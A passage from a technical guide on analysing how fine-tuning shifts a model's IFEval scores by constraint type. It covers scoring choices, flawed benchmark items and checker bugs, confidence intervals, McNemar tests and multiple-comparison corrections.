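| Choose from these options | 10 | 100% | 50.0% | −50.0 | 0 | 5 |
| The other 19 types | 625 | 82.7% | 82.7% | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| **All** | **834** | **81.4%** | **81.4%** | **0** | **59** | **59** |

The last two columns show what the shift leaves out. "Number of words" has a shift of zero, yet 14 of its 52 constraints flipped. This could be chance, or the fine-tuned model could be writing longer responses, which would help with minimum lengths and hurt with maximum ones. The length explanation is easy to check with the parameters and word counts in the records. The columns also matter for significance tests, which depend on how many examples flipped in each direction.

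A full breakdown lists all 25 types, with the nine categories above them or in a second table. Sorting the rows by support, or keeping IFEval's order, is safer than sorting by shift. Rare types have the noisiest shifts, so sorting by shift tends to put the least reliable figures at the top and bottom, where readers look first.

### Strict or loose scoring

Zhou and colleagues used strict scores in their published breakdown, while *IndicIFEval*, a version of the benchmark for 14 Indian languages, reports loose ones. Since the records already contain both, it makes sense to use the score that suits the model's use in the main table and add the shift under the other as an extra column.

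The gap between the strict and loose shifts can suggest that several drops share one cause. For example, fine-tuning on helpdesk conversations might teach a model to open with "Sure, here you go:" on its own line. Strict scores would then fall for several seemingly unrelated types, including "no commas", "all lowercase", "whole response in quotation marks" and "JSON output", because each applies to the entire response. Much of the loss would disappear under loose scoring. With only the strict table, a reader could mistake this one new habit for four broken abilities. But if a type falls equally under both kinds of scoring, the cause could still be a habit that the three clean-ups don't remove, such as a two-line introduction.

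### Averaging over constraints or over categories

A breakdown usually ends with a total, which can count either every constraint or every category equally. The two totals can disagree about whether the model improved:

| | Support | Base | Fine-tuned | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 66 | 45 met (68.2%) | 54 met (81.8%) | +13.6 |
| Language | 31 | 30 met (96.8%) | 24 met (77.4%) | −19.4 |
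| **Every constraint equal** | 97 | 77.3% | 80.4% | **+3.1** |
| **Every category equal** | | 82.5% | 79.6% | **−2.9** |

The model gained nine passes and lost six, so it meets three more constraints than before. But the losses are in a smaller category, where they make up a larger share of the constraints than the gains do in theirs.

Weighting every constraint equally reproduces the benchmark's own constraint-level score, so the result can be compared with other people's figures. It is also steadier than averaging over categories. Averaging over categories stops the 163 keyword constraints from outweighing the 31 language ones, which is reasonable if each ability matters for its own sake. But the result then depends on where the category boundaries are, and a single language response counts about five times as much as a keyword one.

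The constraint-level total is the better default. If the category average has the opposite sign, the table should include both, since neither is the definitive measure of overall improvement.

### Prompts with constraints from several categories

Prompts that span several categories complicate only prompt-level accuracy by category. Counting the whole prompt under every category it touches makes one failure look like several. In the Raymond III response, the comma after "Sure" would lower the scores for length and format, although the response met both of those constraints. It is better to count a prompt as passing in a category if the response meets all of the prompt's constraints from that category. This is nearly the same as constraint-level scoring, because a prompt with randomly chosen constraints rarely has two from the same category.

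A third approach uses only the 305 prompts that have a single constraint. This removes interference between constraints, such as a ban on commas that leads a model to write shorter responses. But it leaves an average of only 12 prompts per constraint type, so it works better as a check on a surprising row than as the main table.

### Missing and cut-off responses

Google's script marks an empty response as failing every constraint and stops with an error if a response is missing. Other software may skip the prompt, so that the two runs no longer cover the same prompts.

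How to treat a gap depends on its cause. If a server timed out, the developer should run the prompt again. If that is impossible, the developer should remove the prompt from both models' results and report the number removed in the table. If the response is empty or repeats itself until it reaches the length limit, the developer should keep it and score it as it stands, because the model produced it and a user would have received it.

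A response that was still making sense when it hit the limit is harder to classify. Such responses mainly fail constraints on the end of the text, such as a closing phrase, a postscript, a final quotation mark, or the last bracket of a JSON object. They can easily pass "no commas" or a maximum length. If fine-tuning makes a model's responses longer, a tight limit will therefore cause failures that look like a loss specific to formatting skills.

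Suppose that five of the fine-tuned model's 17 JSON responses were cut off, and that the base model met the constraint on all five of those prompts. The shift for JSON output then has three possible values:

| Treatment of the five cut-off responses | Base | Fine-tuned | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 14 of 17 | 6 of 17 | −47.1 |
| Drop from the fine-tuned run only | 14 of 17 | 6 of 12 | −32.4 |
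| Drop from both runs | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | −25.0 |

The middle row is wrong because it compares different prompts. The other two rows are both valid. The first measures how often a user with this length limit gets usable JSON, and the last measures how well the model writes JSON when it finishes its response. Running both models again with a higher limit is better than choosing between these two rows. In either case, the number of cut-off responses for each model belongs beside the table.

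The problem grows with the number of models. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 models follow rules while working as coding agents. Only 2,430 of 3,342 combinations of task, round and rule (73%) had a clear pass or fail for all 12. They published scores based on all available results, then repeated the main comparison on the shared 73%, and its direction stayed the same for every model. Scoring both ways also suits a before-and-after comparison with many missing results, because the prompts that drop out are seldom a random selection.

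In coding tasks, too, one failure can cause others. If an agent never creates a file, it fails every rule about the file's contents. Huang and colleagues count one of these failures and mark the others as having had no opportunity to pass. The problem is milder in IFEval, where one empty response can add failures to three rows.

### Categories are a choice

The nine categories are only one way to group IFEval's 25 constraint types. In *IndicIFEval*, Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) found 25 rows too fragmented for their analysis and regrouped the types into five categories: English, keyword, format, length and language. Their keyword category has 13 types, including "no commas", "title in double angle brackets" and "choose from these options". It also includes "number of paragraphs plus a set first word", which IFEval puts under length.

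With the supports of the English IFEval, their keyword category would hold 436 of the 834 constraints. Applying both groupings to the invented results in the 25-type table gives two different accounts of the same responses:

| IFEval's categories | Shift (points) | IndicIFEval's categories | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | +22.7 | Keyword | +3.7 |
| Keywords | +3.7 | Format | −5.4 |
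| Detectable format | −8.3 | Language | −25.8 |
| Language | −25.8 | English | 0 |
| The other five | 0 | Length | 0 |

In the five-category version, the large gain on commas almost disappears, and the collapse of "choose from these options" is now inside a category that improved. The plain average over categories falls by 5.5 points with these five categories, compared with 0.9 points with IFEval's nine. Jayakumar and colleagues average over the types within a category instead of pooling the constraints. With their method, the keyword category goes from a gain of 3.7 points to a loss of 0.7.

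Both groupings are reasonable. Jayakumar and colleagues needed a separate English category because most of the scripts they tested don't have capital letters, so prompts about capitals had to ask for a response in English. A developer with a different purpose will find other groupings more useful, such as one for all constraints whose violation would break a program.

#### Constraints with more than one label

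In IFEval, every constraint belongs to exactly one type and one category. This is convenient but a little artificial, since the set-first-word type, for example, concerns both length and wording. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) allows more than one label per constraint. It tests whether language models can judge individual constraints correctly, and it sorts constraints by the kind of checking they need, such as counting or comparing facts. Of its 653 constraints, 64 (9.8%) have more than one label, for instance because a judge has to check both the content and its format.

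With overlapping labels, the supports add up to 717 instead of 653, and the row shifts no longer combine into the aggregate shift. A flip on a constraint with two labels appears in two rows and can look like two separate findings. Giving each label half the weight or naming one label as the main one avoids this. Counting the constraint in full in both rows is also fine, as long as the rows are marked as overlapping and the total is calculated from the constraints themselves.

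#### Sorting by the model's default habits

A grouping can also depend on how models behave. A model that meets the constraint "write at least 300 words" might have written 400 without it. To try to separate such coincidences from real compliance, Huang and colleagues ran their coding tasks on nine models with a rule left out and observed what the models did by default. They labeled the rule as in line with the default, against it, or neutral if at least five of the nine models agreed. This gave labels to 287 of the 642 rules in their library. For the rest, they relied on earlier annotations or on labels of unknown origin.

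All 12 models tested did worse on the rules that oppose default habits than on all rules combined. The gap ranged from 3.6 points for GLM-5.1 to 7.4 for Seed 2.0 Pro, with an average of 5.8. These figures understate the difference, because rules that oppose default habits make up 52% of the results and so lower the overall score too. The average gap between these rules and the remaining ones is about 12 points.

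The direction of this result is more certain than its size. 87% of the verdicts involved a language model, and when Huang and colleagues replaced it with another on a small sample, the two agreed only 62% of the time. But among the rules that code alone could check, all 12 models still did worse on those that went against the default, by 13 points on average. The grouping doesn't prove that conflict with the default causes the failures, since those rules may also be harder in other ways.

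One way of grouping rules can distort the results of another. In the same study, Huang and colleagues also sorted rules by where the agent reads them, such as the system prompt, a project file or the user's message. Rules in the user's message had a pass rate of 54.5%, compared with at least 73.6% for every other location. But every scored rule in the user's message opposed a default, so the low rate can't be attributed to location. It helps to check what else the rules in a weak category have in common before explaining its low score.

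Sorting IFEval's constraints this way would mean removing each constraint from its prompt, running the base model, and applying the checker to the response. Each constraint would need a separate label in each prompt, because 300 words is a normal length for an essay but not for a tweet. The labels should come only from the base model, because a model fine-tuned on brief emails has new habits that would change how the constraints are categorized.

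### Fixing the grouping before seeing the results

Since the grouping can change the result this much, the analyst should choose it before seeing any scores. Otherwise even an honest analyst can create a pattern from noise. Suppose fine-tuning had no effect, and 10% of IFEval's constraints flipped between pass and fail by chance, equally often in each direction. Some types would rise and others would fall. If the analyst then put all the types that rose in one category and all those that fell in another, each category would have roughly 320 constraints on average. One would be up about five points and the other down about five, and the analyst could find a plausible name for each.

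It also helps to define categories by the constraints rather than the failures. In earlier drafts, Huang and colleagues sorted failures into 12 kinds by searching for keywords in the judge's written reasons, but 19% of the failures fitted none of them. They dropped this scheme, partly because readers couldn't reproduce it, and instead grouped failures by what the broken rule demands. Anyone can apply that grouping before running a model, because it depends only on the rules.

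It also gives the number of verdicts in each group, which is needed to compare failure rates. Rules that require an action or set a minimum failed 23.8% of the time, compared with 20.8% for rules that forbid something or set a maximum. The first group accounted for about 77% of the failures, but it also supplied 73% of the verdicts, so its share of failures alone doesn't show that agents tend to fail by doing too little.

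For IFEval, the nine original categories are the natural choice unless there is a specific reason to use others. The data is already labeled with them, and nobody can suspect a developer of having drawn them up to suit one model. The developer should decide at the same time whether to use strict or loose scoring, how to average the results, and how to treat missing responses. If an unexpected pattern appears later, such as losses on every constraint about the end of a response, it is still worth reporting, but as something found afterwards that needs testing on new prompts. Publishing the counts for all 25 types along with the categories lets readers calculate results for other groupings.

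## Checking the scorer before trusting a shift

A breakdown is only as accurate as the verdicts it counts. If a checker is wrong, or tests something other than what the prompt asks for, the score for a constraint type can change even though the model's ability hasn't.

These faults have little effect on the total. Two wrong verdicts change IFEval's constraint-level accuracy by at most 0.24 points. But a fault usually affects one checker or a few similar prompts, so all of its errors fall in a single row of the breakdown. In the "choose from these options" row, which has ten examples, two wrong verdicts can change the accuracy by 20 points.

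### Two bad examples out of ten

It is tempting to assume that scorer faults cancel out because both models face the same ones. They cancel only if both models get the same verdict on every flawed example, and even then the faults make a real shift look smaller. If q is the share of a type's examples that are flawed,

reported shift = (1 − q) × shift on the sound examples + q × shift on the flawed ones.

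Suppose that two of the ten "choose from these options" examples have the wrong options in their parameters, so their verdicts mean nothing. The breakdown shows 8 of 10 for the base model and 6 of 10 for the fine-tuned model, a fall of 20 points. At least three different situations produce that row:

| Verdicts on the two flawed examples | Base, sound examples | Fine-tuned, sound examples | Real shift (points) |
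|---|---|---|---|
| Both models fail both | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | −25 |
| Only the base model passes them | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 |
| Only the fine-tuned model passes them | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | −50 |

The row looks identical whether the fine-tuned model has become somewhat worse, stayed the same or lost half its ability. Reading the ten prompts beside their parameters takes a few minutes and would reveal the problem.

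### Flawed test cases in IFEval

IFEval does contain flawed cases. Dong and colleagues collected them through manual review and community feedback before they tested any models. Their list of revised prompts has 49 entries, 9% of the benchmark, in four classes:

| Flaw | Prompts revised | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The checker doesn't match the prompt | 37 | The prompt asks for "at least 5 sections", but the checker wants exactly five |
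| The parameters contradict the prompt | 5 | The prompt wants the letter "o" at least six times, but the parameters demand fewer than six |
| A typing error misleads the model | 1 | The prompt asks for "exactly 6" asterisks, then shows seven |
| The constraints can't all be met | 6 | The model must repeat a request that contains commas, but use no commas |

Dong and colleagues also repaired a checker. One prompt requires a tweet with at least four hashtags, and its constraint lists "#" as the letter to count, but the original code can count only the letters a to z. At least one other prompt, which requires six exclamation marks, uses the same checker. This constraint type has 33 constraints, so these two prompts can move its pass rate by six percentage points.

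Of the 37 mismatches, 29 concern "all capitals" and "all lowercase", which have only 64 constraints between them. Another four concern "two different responses", three concern the response language, and one concerns the number of paragraphs.

Most of the 29 are usually harmless. The checkers for capitals and lowercase require English text, and although these prompts never mention English, a model will normally answer an English request in English. But a developer who fine-tunes on German support tickets might get a model that correctly answers in all capitals, but in German, and the breakdown would show a collapse in "all capitals".

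The English requirement could also cause the scorer to wrongly fail English responses. On reworded copies of the prompts, GPT-5 met 97.0% of the letter-count constraints but only 80.4% of the all-capitals ones. Dong and colleagues suspect that models are poorly trained to recognise which tokens contain lowercase letters. But counting letters seems harder than writing in capitals, so the language detector may also be at fault. Reading the failed responses would help to identify the cause.

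Incompatible constraints can produce a gain in one category and a loss in another. Suppose all six impossible prompts ask the model to repeat a request that contains commas and also forbid commas. If the base model repeats the commas and the fine-tuned model leaves them out, "no commas" rises by 9 points and "repeat the prompt" falls by 15. Neither model could have satisfied both constraints, so the two shifts reflect only a different choice of which one to follow.

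Copies of the data can differ, so the list of revised prompts is a starting point. For example, Dong and colleagues list prompt 1217 as contradictory, but in at least one public copy its text allows at most 150 words and its parameters require fewer than 151, which is the same limit.

### Scoring the reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, between markers that let software hide it from the user. Some evaluation set-ups give the checkers both the reasoning and the answer. A response can then fail a constraint that the answer alone meets, because the reasoning contains commas and capital letters and counts towards any word limit. A response can also pass falsely if the model mentions a required keyword in its reasoning but leaves it out of the answer.

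In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared RACE, a method that trains one model both to answer prompts and to write criteria for judging answers, with an earlier method, EvoLM. Their evaluation suite runs IFEval's checkers on the full output by default, including any reasoning, so they let both models reason as usual but scored only the final answers. RACE scored 78.2 and their reproduction of EvoLM scored 77.6.

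Those two scores are comparable with each other, but not with the IFEval score in EvoLM's own paper, which was calculated with the reasoning included. Anyone who compared RACE's 78.2 with that score would mistake the effect of deleting the reasoning for an effect of training. That effect may be very large. Elsewhere in their paper, Chen and colleagues report IFEval scores of 38.6 and 38.8 for a model trained on EvoLM's fixed schedule, about half the final-answer score, probably because the full output was scored by default.

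If the checkers score a model's reasoning along with its final answer, fine-tuning can shift the results even when both models are run with the same set-up, because it can change how much the model reasons. Training on short answers might make it stop reasoning altogether. Scores for "no commas" and "all lowercase" would then jump, even if the final answers were no better. Loose scoring would rarely help, since it removes at most one line from each end of the response.

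Since July 2025, lm-evaluation-harness has had an option to strip the reasoning from a model's output, according to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026). The user supplies the marker that ends the reasoning. A model that reaches the length limit before it finishes reasoning never writes that marker, so the text the checkers received in those cases is worth inspecting.

### Rewritten checkers

Two tools that report "IFEval" scores may use different code. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, wrote their own versions of the 25 checkers for a system that looks for prompts a model passes about half the time. When they tested these against the originals, they found three bugs: a fault in how the code separated paragraphs, missing language detection, and an unfinished checker for "repeat the prompt". They abandoned the rewrite and called the original checkers.

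The paragraph bug is easy to introduce because IFEval has two rules for separating paragraphs. The "Number of paragraphs" instruction uses a divider of three asterisks, while the instruction that also specifies a paragraph's first word uses two line breaks. Code that applied one rule to both would misjudge many responses to one of them without affecting the other 23 instruction types.

A checker that always returns a pass is hard to notice because it scores both the original and fine-tuned models at 100%, and the resulting shift of zero looks like stability. context-bench supports only 19 instruction types and passes any it doesn't recognise, so at least six of IFEval's 25 types can't fail there.

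Inspect Evals installs a fork, a separately maintained copy of the official code, instead of rewriting it. A fork can still drift from the original, so both models need to be scored with the same version. The simplest test of any scoring tool is to run the same saved responses through its checkers and Google's, then read every response on which they disagree.

### New habits and cut-off responses

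Even a checker that works as designed can fail a response that most people would accept. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model bolds that sentence, the asterisks make a simple text match fail. Fine-tuning can easily introduce such formatting habits, because the training examples often share a style.

| What the fine-tuned model now does | What can fail under strict scoring | Loose scoring |
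|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Sure, here it is:" on its own line | No commas, all lowercase, JSON output | Usually passes |
| Starts a one-line answer with "Sure," | No commas | Fails, because removing the line leaves nothing |
| Puts the closing phrase in bold | Set closing phrase | Passes |
| Adds a summary with three more bullet points | Exactly three bullet points | Fails, because only one line can go |
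| Writes more and hits the length limit | Closing phrase, final quotation mark, JSON output | Fails, because no clean-up adds missing text |

If the score for a constraint type falls much further under strict scoring than under loose scoring, the extra failures come from something that the loose scorer's clean-ups remove. This accounts for most of GPT-5.6 Sol's decline on IFBench. The model may still have broken the constraint, because removing a line can also make a real failure pass, such as a response with four bullet points when the prompt asked for exactly three.

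A small gap between the strict and loose scores doesn't prove that the checker is sound. The hashtag prompt, for example, is unreliable under both. Loose scoring can turn failures into passes but never the reverse, so comparing the two scores can't reveal a checker that is too lenient.

### A routine for checking the scorer

Audits of other benchmarks have found scoring that was too lenient and scoring that was too strict. *Veritas* (2026) tested the official scoring of benchmarks for AI agents by running deliberately chosen solutions through it. On 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the reference solution still received full marks after one block of its changes was removed. Most of the defects in that audit made the scoring too lenient.

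*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes the opposite pattern in a test suite for coding agents. Of 28 defects, 24 caused good work to be rejected and two caused bad work to be accepted. In all but one case, the developers had initially blamed the model. The two audits may differ partly because they used different methods. Testing deliberately wrong solutions tends to reveal lenient scoring, while investigating puzzling failures tends to reveal overly strict scoring, so a good routine does both.

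#### Run the checkers on hand-made responses

Each constraint type needs at least one response that should pass and one that should narrowly fail:

| Constraint | Should pass | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| At least 300 words | 300 words | 299 words |
| No commas | Text with semicolons | The same text with one comma in the last line |
| JSON output, markdown ticks allowed | A valid object inside ticks | The same object without its last bracket |
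| Exactly three bullet points | Three | Four |
| Set closing phrase | The phrase as the last words | The phrase, then "Hope this helps!" |

The expected verdicts should come from reading the prompt. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* points out that expectations copied from the code test nothing.

Such tests can still miss faults. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that a check of a scorer with 16 deliberately broken programs caught 15 of them. It missed a program that wrongly reordered the user's list because the test list was already in order. Similarly, a test of the "forbidden words" checker is useless unless the response contains the forbidden word, preferably once with a capital letter.

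#### Check that the prompts can be met

For an instruction type with few prompts, an analyst can write one valid response to each prompt and run it through the checker. If no response can satisfy both the prompt and the checker, the test case is flawed.

A language model can help screen larger types. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini each prompt, its parameters, and the checker's code, and it flagged 898 of 900 cases with planted errors. They had refined their instructions on those same 900 cases, so the rate may be lower elsewhere. They also designed the screening to err toward flagging too much, so a person still has to review the results.

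#### Read every flip in the types that moved most

In the invented 25-type breakdown, the five types that moved have 56 flips in total, few enough to read in an afternoon. The reader needs the prompt, the parameters and both responses, ideally without knowing which model wrote which. The reader can then classify each flip as a real change in following the constraint, a new habit, a cut-off or empty response, or a flawed test case.

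Reading the responses can reveal problems that scores alone don't show. In *Incorrect ifeval benchmark*, DavidGF reported that a fine-tuned Gemma 2 model scored poorly on IFEval in a public ranking, although its other results looked normal. Most of the saved responses were empty. The ranking's staff re-ran the model and got the same result. The developer's own runs worked, and nobody found the cause of the difference.

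Reading only the flips misses any scorer fault that gives both models the same verdict, so it also helps to read a few cases from each type that both models failed and a few that both passed.

#### Re-score without the flawed cases

When the analyst finds a fault, they should correct or exclude the case for both models. Overruling verdicts only where the fine-tuned model lost would bias the result in its favour. The analyst should exclude a case because of a fault in the prompt, the parameters or the checker, not because of how either model scored.

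The type of repair determines whether the models have to run again. Dong and colleagues resolved the contradictions by rewriting the prompts to fit the parameters, which requires new responses. An analyst with saved responses can often change the parameters to fit the prompt instead, then re-score. Excluding a case is the last resort when a type has few constraints. Dropping all 29 revised prompts on capitals and lowercase, for example, would cut those two types from 64 constraints to 35, mostly because of a flaw that matters only if a model answers in another language.

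In the invented breakdown, "respond only in a given language" fell from 30 of 31 to 22 of 31. IFEval has three flawed prompts of this type, including one that asks for a joke entirely in Swahili but also requires the English words "thursday" and "amalgamation". If the base model passed all three and the fine-tuned model failed them, excluding them would change the scores to 27 of 28 and 22 of 28. The drop would then be 17.9 points instead of 25.8, so the flawed prompts would explain some, but not most, of the loss. Publishing both figures, with the numbers of the excluded prompts, lets readers judge the exclusions.

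## What a category with few examples can and cannot show

A row may rest on too few verdicts, even when all of them are correct. Suppose the checker for "choose from these options" is sound, all ten prompts are fair, and the model's passes fall from 9 to 6 after fine-tuning. The score on these ten prompts did fall by 30 points, but a developer usually wants to know about all the similar prompts that users will write, and ten is a small sample of those. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats every benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary set of questions. Chance then affects which prompts are in the benchmark and, if the models sample their responses, which response each prompt gets.

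### The range around one pass rate

A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true rate. A good method for 95% intervals produces ranges that contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval does this by including every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, meaning that the result lies within 1.96 standard deviations of it. For n examples and an observed rate p, with z = 1.96, the interval is centre ± half-width, where

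centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²).

If a model passes 9 out of 10 examples in a category, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from 60% to 98%. If it passes 6 out of 10, the interval runs from 31% to 83%. A model with a true pass rate of 75% could easily have produced either result.

Many evaluation tools use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which rests on the normal approximation, the assumption that chance errors follow a bell curve. This works well with thousands of examples but badly with ten:

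| Result | Wilson interval | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | 30% to 90% |
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% | 71% to 109% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| 45 of 66 | 56% to 78% | 57% to 79% |
| 60 of 66 | 82% to 96% | 84% to 98% |

The simpler formula estimates the chance error from the observed rate. If a model passes all ten examples, the estimated error is zero, and the formula implies complete certainty. A model with a true rate of 90% has a 35% chance of passing all ten, so the formula's supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time, compared with 93% for the Wilson interval.

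Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the methods on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the mathematical basis for the normal approximation.) Even with 100 questions, the simpler formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed results, also did poorly. If the observed result is ten passes out of ten, every new sample is also ten passes, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which gives nearly the same ranges here. They also point out that a large benchmark doesn't justify the normal approximation for its parts. For example, IFEval's 834 constraints don't justify using it for a type that has only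 ten.

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so overlap alone doesn't show that nothing has changed. *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) tested five models on 1,365 questions about medical scanning. The intervals for GPT-5.4 (96.0% to 97.8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (94.0% to 96.2%) overlapped slightly, yet a direct test of the difference gave p = 0.0018.

### Only flips carry information about the shift

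The direct test is more sensitive because both models answered the same prompts. A prompt that both models pass, or both fail, gives no sign of which is better. McNemar's test therefore ignores those prompts and looks only at the flips. If fine-tuning made no overall difference to a constraint type, a flip should be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the real one. With m flips, of which k went in the less common direction,

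p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)] / 2^m,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i flips out of m. If the split is even, p is 1. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

Two types can have the same net loss and very different p-values. If a type lost four passes and gained none, p is 0.125. If it lost 12 and gained 8, also a net loss of four, p is about 0.50, because 20 coin tosses often split that unevenly. If five results flip in the same direction, p is 0.0625, and if six do, it is 0.031. A type therefore needs at least six flips to reach significance, and if it has only six, all must be in the same direction. In the example that fell from 9 passes to 6, the model either lost three and gained none (p = 0.25) or lost four and gained one (p = 0.375).

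The size of the shift is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) fine-tuned four small models with LoRA on Arabic texts and ran each test three times with the answer options in different orders. In one run, the Fanar model lost 3.5 points on 198 proverbs, which was significant (p = 0.039). In another, Llama 3.1 gained 8 points on 150 idioms, which was not significant. The difference is explained by how many answers changed between right and wrong. Fanar's p-value fits eight losses and one gain, whereas Llama's net gain of 12 items could have missed significance only if it also had at least ten losses.

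The exact test is also very cautious. With few flips, only a few p-values are possible, and often none falls just below 0.05. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the test's false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. With 10 to 30 pairs, the average was 0.9%, far below the permitted 5%. They advise against using the exact test and recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. The mid-p test isn't guaranteed to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, but it did so in all of their scenarios. Under this test, five flips in the same direction are enough for significance at the 0.05 level (p = 0.031).

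Evaluations of language models still often use the exact test. *FRIEDA* (2025), a benchmark of map reading, applies it to any category with fewer than 50 disagreements between two models. Either version is defensible if the analyst chooses it before seeing the results. These are the p-values for the invented 25-type breakdown:

| Constraint type | Support | Gained | Lost | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
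| No commas | 66 | 18 | 3 | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |
| Respond only in a given language | 31 | 0 | 8 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 |
| JSON output | 17 | 1 | 9 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| Choose from these options | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Letter a set number of times | 33 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Number of words | 52 | 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The "Choose from these options" category has the largest shift in the table, −50 points, but the exact test does not find it significant, even without correcting for multiple comparisons.

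#### An interval for the shift

A p-value doesn't show how large a change might be, so a row also needs an interval for its shift. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives a formula that uses only the flips. With b losses and c gains among n examples, the shift is (c − b)/n, and its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the shift. On that study's sets of 100 questions, these standard errors were 18% to 91% as large as those from a formula that ignores the pairing.

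For "no commas", the formula gives a gain of 22.7 points, with an interval from 10 to 35. For a type with ten examples, four losses and no gains, it gives an interval from −70 to −10, which excludes zero even though the exact test gives p = 0.125. The formula relies on the normal approximation, which makes its intervals too narrow in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues found this problem in paired comparisons too, and recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing.

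#### What a type of each size can reveal

The six-flip rule sets a minimum on the shift that the exact test can detect for each type. The last column uses a stricter threshold that allows for testing all 25 types:

| Constraint type | Support | Smallest shift with p below 0.05 | Smallest shift after correction for 25 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose from these options | 10 | 60 points | 100 points |
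| Paragraphs plus a set first word | 12 | 50 points | 83 points |
| JSON output | 17 | 35 points | 59 points |
| Respond only in a given language | 31 | 19 points | 32 points |
| Number of words | 52 | 12 points | 19 points |
| No commas | 66 | 9 points | 15 points |

These figures assume that no example flips the other way, so the real requirement is usually higher. Suppose fine-tuning causes a 30-point fall, with 35% of all such prompts going from pass to fail and 5% from fail to pass. The exact test would detect this fall about 7% of the time with ten examples and well over 90% of the time with 66. The chance of detecting a real change is called the test's power, and for IFEval's rarest types it is close to zero unless the model's behaviour changes almost completely.

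### The problem of many rows

A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for one test, but a breakdown by type involves 25 tests. If the types were independent and nothing had really changed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72%. That is an upper limit, because the tests' actual false-alarm rates are usually below 5%. With the average rates that Fagerland and colleagues report for types of roughly these sizes, the chance would be about a third for the exact test and just over half for mid-p. Those figures may be too low, because the averages cover many scenarios with extreme pass rates, where false alarms are rarer.

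The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 25 types, each needs a p-value of at most 0.002, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole table below 5%. A type with ten examples can then reach significance only if the base model passes all ten and the fine-tuned model fails all ten, or the reverse (p = 0.00195).

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/25, the next with 0.05/24, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) uses it to compare base and fine-tuned models on legal exams, with 36 groups of 100 questions each. For the smallest p-value there to pass, its group needs at least 11 flips in the same direction.

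Such strictness suits a published claim that a particular ability declined better than it suits a search for problems, because it misses many of them. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups such as patients of different ages, warns that correcting for a large number of tests makes null results likely even where differences are substantial.

Controlling the false-discovery rate is less strict. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the flagged rows, typically to 5% or 10%. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the first with 0.05/25, the second with 2 × 0.05/25, and so on, then flags every row up to the last one that passes. Real changes in some rows therefore make it easier for others to be flagged.

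In the invented breakdown, assuming that nothing unusual happened in the other 19 types, only "no commas" is significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. It is also the only significant type under Benjamini–Hochberg with exact p-values. With mid-p values, Benjamini–Hochberg also flags the language type, because its p-value of 0.0039 is just below the second threshold of 0.004. JSON output isn't significant under any of these methods, although it lost more than half of its passes. An analyst who tried each combination and reported the most convenient one would lose the protection against false positives, so the choice of correction is one to make in advance.

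The analyst also has to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg to all 408 comparisons in its main analysis together, but to each model's 22 comparisons separately in a secondary analysis. Radau applied Bonferroni to the nine categories within each pair of models. With ten pairs, the chance of at least one false positive among the 90 comparisons was still above 5%. Six comparisons were significant, three of them in the largest category, which has 406 questions. The same problem arises when a developer tests four fine-tuned versions of a model and reports the most interesting table, because that involves 100 tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) concludes that claims about how several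 models rank need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

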